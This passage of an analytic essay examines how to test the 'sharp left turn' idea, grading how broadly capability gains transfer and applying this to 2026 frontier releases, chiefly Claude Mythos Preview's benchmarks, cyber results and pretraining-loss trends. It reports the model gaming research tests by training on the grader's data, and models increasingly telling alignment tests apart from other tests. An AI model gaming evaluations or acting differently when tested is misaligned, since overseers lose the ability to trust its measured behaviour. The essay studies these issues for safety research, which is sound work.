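A demanding standard may exclude every experiment that is safe to run. If only a system with something like human generality can reach grade 4, researchers would have to wait until the danger arrives to study it. The LessWrong essay *it matters when the first sharp left turn happens* argues that researchers can observe many alignment failures and learn from them if the first sharp left turn happens in weak models. If it happens near human level, they get no such practice and have no superhuman models to help with the research. The essay proposes putting weak models in environments that encourage alignment failure.

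A low standard can also be a problem, because it can let through far more narrow jumps than broad ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose researchers find 100 jumps, of which five are broad. If a gain in any two held-out domains is enough, all five broad jumps might pass along with 57 narrow ones, so only 8 per cent of the "small sharp left turns" in the literature would be broad. If a stricter standard lets through four broad jumps and one narrow one, 80 per cent would be broad. Researchers who developed an alignment method on the jumps that passed the lower standard would mostly be testing it on narrow ones.

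The worry about safety is much weaker because all five grades measure how far a gain spreads, not how capable the model is. A small model could rise from 40 to 50 per cent on one-page contracts, three-city trips and haggling over a bicycle, which would be a broad gain, and still be harmless. The team can choose tasks easy enough for a weak model, as long as the tasks differ enough from each other.

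Some believers in a core of general intelligence may reply that weak models never make broad jumps because they can't reach the threshold for one. Researchers could then create a broad jump themselves. They could withhold a skill or tool that many domains depend on, such as retained reasoning, train the model's alignment without it, and then restore it. If performance rises in ten of twelve domains at once, the team can study what happens to the restrictions the model learned in alignment training. This would be a fair test of alignment during a broad gain, but because the team arranged the gain, it would not be evidence that broad gains happen on their own.

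Yudkowsky and Soares raise an objection that no standard for transfer can answer. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that is safe to test has no realistic option of killing everyone, while the AI that matters does. They compare such a test to making a co-worker, Bob, the mock dictator of a town to find out whether he would abuse real power over a country. The townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is poor evidence. Fooling a weaker AI into thinking it could kill everyone doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that falls for fake options differs from one that recognizes real ones.

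This limits what a reassuring result can establish, at grade 5 as much as at grade 1. It matters less for a bad result. If Bob starts jailing his critics in the mock town, that is reason enough not to let him run a country. Likewise, if a harmless model's restrictions fail in nine of the eleven domains where its abilities rose, and more of the same training doesn't repair them, developers have good reason not to rely on that training in a stronger system.

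Researchers should therefore use the label "small sharp left turn" only for experiments that reach grade 4 and also show alignment failing in the same domains. Experiments at grades 1 to 3 can still be worth doing to study abrupt learning or the limits of a particular restriction, if researchers describe them that way. Anyone who claims to have reproduced the kind of generality Soares has in mind should have to show grade 5.

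## Applying the tests to frontier model releases

Few people will ever run the twelve-domain experiment. Most judgements about sudden gains start from the table of scores that a company publishes with a new model. A release is a poor experiment because nobody designs it to test transfer, but the models are far more capable than the ones most researchers can train themselves.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its predecessor

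Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners, largely because of its skill at finding and exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) compares it with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous leading model. Some of Opus 4.6's scores were already so high that a gain in points looks small, so the table below also shows the share of its errors that Mythos Preview removed. This is the gain divided by the room left for improvement.

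The last column shows the better score of two rival models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, where Anthropic lists one.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Errors removed | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 (mathematical proofs) | 42.3% | 97.6% | 96% | 95.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 80.8% | 93.9% | 68% | 80.6% |
| GraphWalks (tracing links in very long inputs) | 38.7% | 80.0% | 67% | 21.4% |
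| CharXiv, no tools (reading scientific charts) | 61.5% | 86.1% | 64% | – |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repairs) | 53.4% | 77.8% | 52% | 57.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 65.4% | 82.0% | 48% | 75.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 91.3% | 94.5% | 37% | 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools (expert questions) | 40.0% | 56.8% | 28% | 44.4% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 79.6% | 25% | 75.0% |
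| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 83.7% | 86.9% | 20% | – |
| MMMLU (academic subjects in 14 languages) | 91.1% | 92.7% | 18% | 92.6–93.6% |

The gain is broad but uneven. All eleven scores rose, though the share of errors removed ranges from 18 to 96 per cent, with a median of 48 per cent.

The exact order of the rows is not very reliable, because it depends partly on how improvement is measured. Mythos Preview removed a larger share of errors on GPQA than on Humanity's Last Exam, yet its odds of a correct answer rose by a factor of 1.6 on GPQA and 2.0 on the exam. Faulty questions matter even more near the top of a scale. If four in every hundred GPQA questions had a wrong answer key, a model that answered every question correctly would score only 96 per cent, and Mythos Preview would have removed 68 per cent of the avoidable errors, the same share as on SWE-bench Verified.

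Comparing Mythos Preview with rival models changes the interpretation more. Its 55-point rise on USAMO, an American olympiad for school students, is the most striking in the table, but GPT-5.4 had already scored 95.2 per cent, so most of the rise was Anthropic catching up. Mythos Preview was well ahead of every rival at repairing software, at handling very long inputs and on Humanity's Last Exam, and about level on GPQA and MMMLU. Comparing a model with its predecessor can show whether one company's training changed, but judging whether AI in general took a leap requires comparing it with the best earlier model from any company.

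### Checking the scores

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain the USAMO result, because the exam took place after the model's training data ended. But the exam has only six problems. Anthropic also scored Opus 4.6 at 42.3 per cent, while MathArena, the group whose grading method Anthropic copied, had scored it at 47.0. Two of the three AI judges were Anthropic's own models, although the third, Google's, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

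On the SWE-bench tests, Anthropic looked for memorized solutions by having a model compare each answer with the official one. Removing the suspicious problems, which made up 8 to 15 per cent of each test, narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. Some memorization probably occurred, though. As Anthropic put the suspicious problems back in, Mythos Preview's score stayed level while the older models' scores fell, which suggests that Mythos Preview had memorized solutions to some of the harder ones. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that the software is usable. According to METR's *Notes*, a page of short research updates, project maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by recent AI agents.

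The CharXiv gain is partly due to a change in grading. Anthropic began showing the grading model the tested model's reasoning, which noticeably lowered Opus 4.6's score but hardly affected any others. The smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73.1 per cent on the same test. Mythos Preview made 48 per cent fewer errors than Sonnet 4.6, compared with 64 per cent fewer than Opus 4.6.

Scores can also understate a gain. On BrowseComp, Mythos Preview improved by only 3.2 points, but it used about a fifth as much text per task. On Terminal-Bench, its published lead over GPT-5.4 was 7 points. The lead grew to 17 when Anthropic repaired some faulty tasks and allowed about four times as long, because the original time limits had been holding Mythos Preview back.

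None of these corrections comes close to erasing the gain, but they can't make up for the similarity between the domains. Two of the eleven rows in Anthropic's summary table cover software repair, command-line work is closely related to it, and several other rows consist of academic questions with short answers. The table contains nothing like price negotiation or the legal code of a fictional island.

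The release also bears on claim 2, that alignment techniques fail as capabilities generalize. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model by essentially all available measures, but warns that its rare misaligned actions can be very concerning because it is so capable. In tests of AI research, the model cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen in those tests before. In one, it found the data the grader would use and trained a forecasting model on that data. Better alignment scores count against claim 2 only if the model behaves the same way outside tests, which is getting harder to assume. METR's notes include a November 2026 study in which recent models were increasingly able to tell alignment tests from capability tests.

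### A jump within cybersecurity

Anthropic made its strongest claims for Mythos Preview in security. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw in software from building an attack that exploits it. It combines about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them about exploiting flaws, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

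The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organizations exceeded their 2025 level by 142 per cent in April and 262 per cent in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million in credits for the search, so older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. On curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

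An experimenter who had treated cybersecurity as one domain would have recorded a single large gain and missed this difference. Task length may also explain some of the unevenness. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports continued improvement on security puzzles and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Better reliability on single steps could produce that pattern by itself, since it raises success on long tasks far more than on short ones.

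Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify in Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from earlier AI models, and keeps the details confidential. This explanation concerns the model's progress in general, and it could hold whether the model was trained intensively on security exercises or became good at security because it became good at code. The security gain would be transfer only in the second case.

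### The index since reasoning models

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows comparisons across more than three years of releases, rather than just one release. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Since then, according to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without such reasoning. There was also a one-time jump in September 2024, when the fitted line for reasoning models was almost 5 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

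Scores showed no sign of a second break by 1 September 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had the highest score at 162.5, and the trend for that date was 162.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored about two points below the extended trend line, well within its margin of error. Scores like these were to be expected from the trend in earlier releases, although each of the year's models seemed startling on its own.

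The step in 2024 is the closest thing in the public record to a bottleneck skill arriving. A model that learns to reason at length can use that skill on almost any written problem, and an index built from dozens of benchmarks began rising faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of the four measures it tested: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. But all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately worked on and where reinforcement learning is easy to apply because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks.

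The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models have five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, a format that recent training has not concentrated on. So even within programming the speed-up may depend on how closely a test resembles the training. (WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could easily miss a change.)

The date of the break also differs between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's only in late 2025. He suggests that both breaks came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. On this account, the industry's trend line bent in 2024 because OpenAI was in the lead. Anthropic's later rise looks similar in Epoch AI's data, where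 the company's best score rose 7.5 points between February and June 2026, while the trend rose less than 5.

Anthropic had also noticed the bend. It built its own version of the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It found that progress leading up to Mythos Preview was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on which of three earlier models marks the start of the faster period. Few benchmarks were hard enough to place the new model precisely, and Anthropic accepts that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the bend look larger or smaller. In *Claude Mythos #3*, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz allows for the model's greater size and the time that had passed, and doesn't consider it a break in the trend.

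### Solved problems in mathematics

The most spectacular results of 2026 were in mathematics, where AI systems solved a series of famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November. These results are better evidence of new mathematical ability than any benchmark, because they can't be an artefact of partial credit and there were no existing answers to leak.

However, the solved problems are evidence about mathematics specifically. Companies train their models heavily on the subject, and systems can use proof-checking software to find out whether they have succeeded. Ngo and Yudkowsky both accepted in 2021 that an AI might prove a famous theorem without having general intelligence. The results show a large gain in one domain but do little to settle the disagreement between the two men. Scores from the same models in fields without such software would help settle it.

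### A sudden fall in prediction error

A different kind of break appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that the methods of building AI products mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If he is right, an abrupt fall in loss should come with gains in many abilities.

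METR's analysis of the record, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the figures for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token grew by 2 per cent a year in the first period and 17 per cent a year in the second.

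All the test text came from OpenAI's own code. The text was held out of training, but it belongs to one of the domains on which companies train hardest. More or better code in the pretraining data would lower the loss on this text but might not improve the prediction of contracts or poems. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that the sample is small and that changes in tokenization may have distorted the comparison. He also quotes Yudkowsky's response to the chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

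A model's score on the capabilities index can be much higher than another's even when their losses are similar. Mowshowitz notes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, yet the index rose from 126 to 153. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. They had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Loss doesn't capture that stage of training because it describes the model before reinforcement learning begins, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

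Since February 2026 the reverse has happened, with loss breaking its trend while the index has not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Someone who followed only the index would have missed the 2026 break, but following the loss alone would have meant missing most of the progress in the three years before it.

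The break may not reflect faster research either. On LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In an invented example, research makes it possible to lower the loss by 0.05 each year, but a company applies none of it for two years and all of it in the third. The loss stays flat for two years and then falls by 0.15 in one, although research moved at the same speed throughout. gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. He also guesses that the model that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, came from this round of improved pretraining. If so, the advances in mathematics and in predicting code would share a cause, which would support the claim that the gains are broad.

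### What outsiders can't check

Claim 1 requires good performance in domains that nobody optimized the system for. A release can show the performance, but to check the rest of the claim, an outsider would need to know what the company trained on. Anthropic describes the training data for Mythos Preview as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. An outsider can't tell from that description whether the data included practice negotiations, or how many. The reinforcement learning tasks matter just as much, because rewarding a model for good contracts optimizes it for legal work even if the pretraining data contained no new legal text.

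This gap is serious because data seem to drive much of the progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with every combination of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Frontier models are much larger, so the ratio may not hold for them. But if it is similar, Pope's explanation, that the training data became broader, is the first to consider for a broad gain in any release, and it is the one outsiders can't test.

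Companies also change several things at once. Epoch AI notes that more computation per answer, heavier reinforcement learning and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months of 2024. A company would have to train eight models, one for every mix of old and new, to separate the effects of three such changes and their combinations, but the public usually sees only the old model and the new one.

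Comparing different versions of the same model partly avoids this problem. Epoch AI's security review covers both an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, and the much stronger version that Anthropic gave to partners in April. Presumably the two versions were the same size and shared most of their pretraining. If outside testers could try both on contract law, price negotiation and a newly invented legal code, they would learn whether the later training had raised those scores as well. They would still have to rely on the company's account of what the later training contained.

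Nobody outside Anthropic can place Mythos Preview above grade 2 on the five-grade scale, because the higher grades require domains known to be held out. An independent reviewer with inside access could in principle confirm which domains were held out, but might not be allowed to show the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined a different question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.
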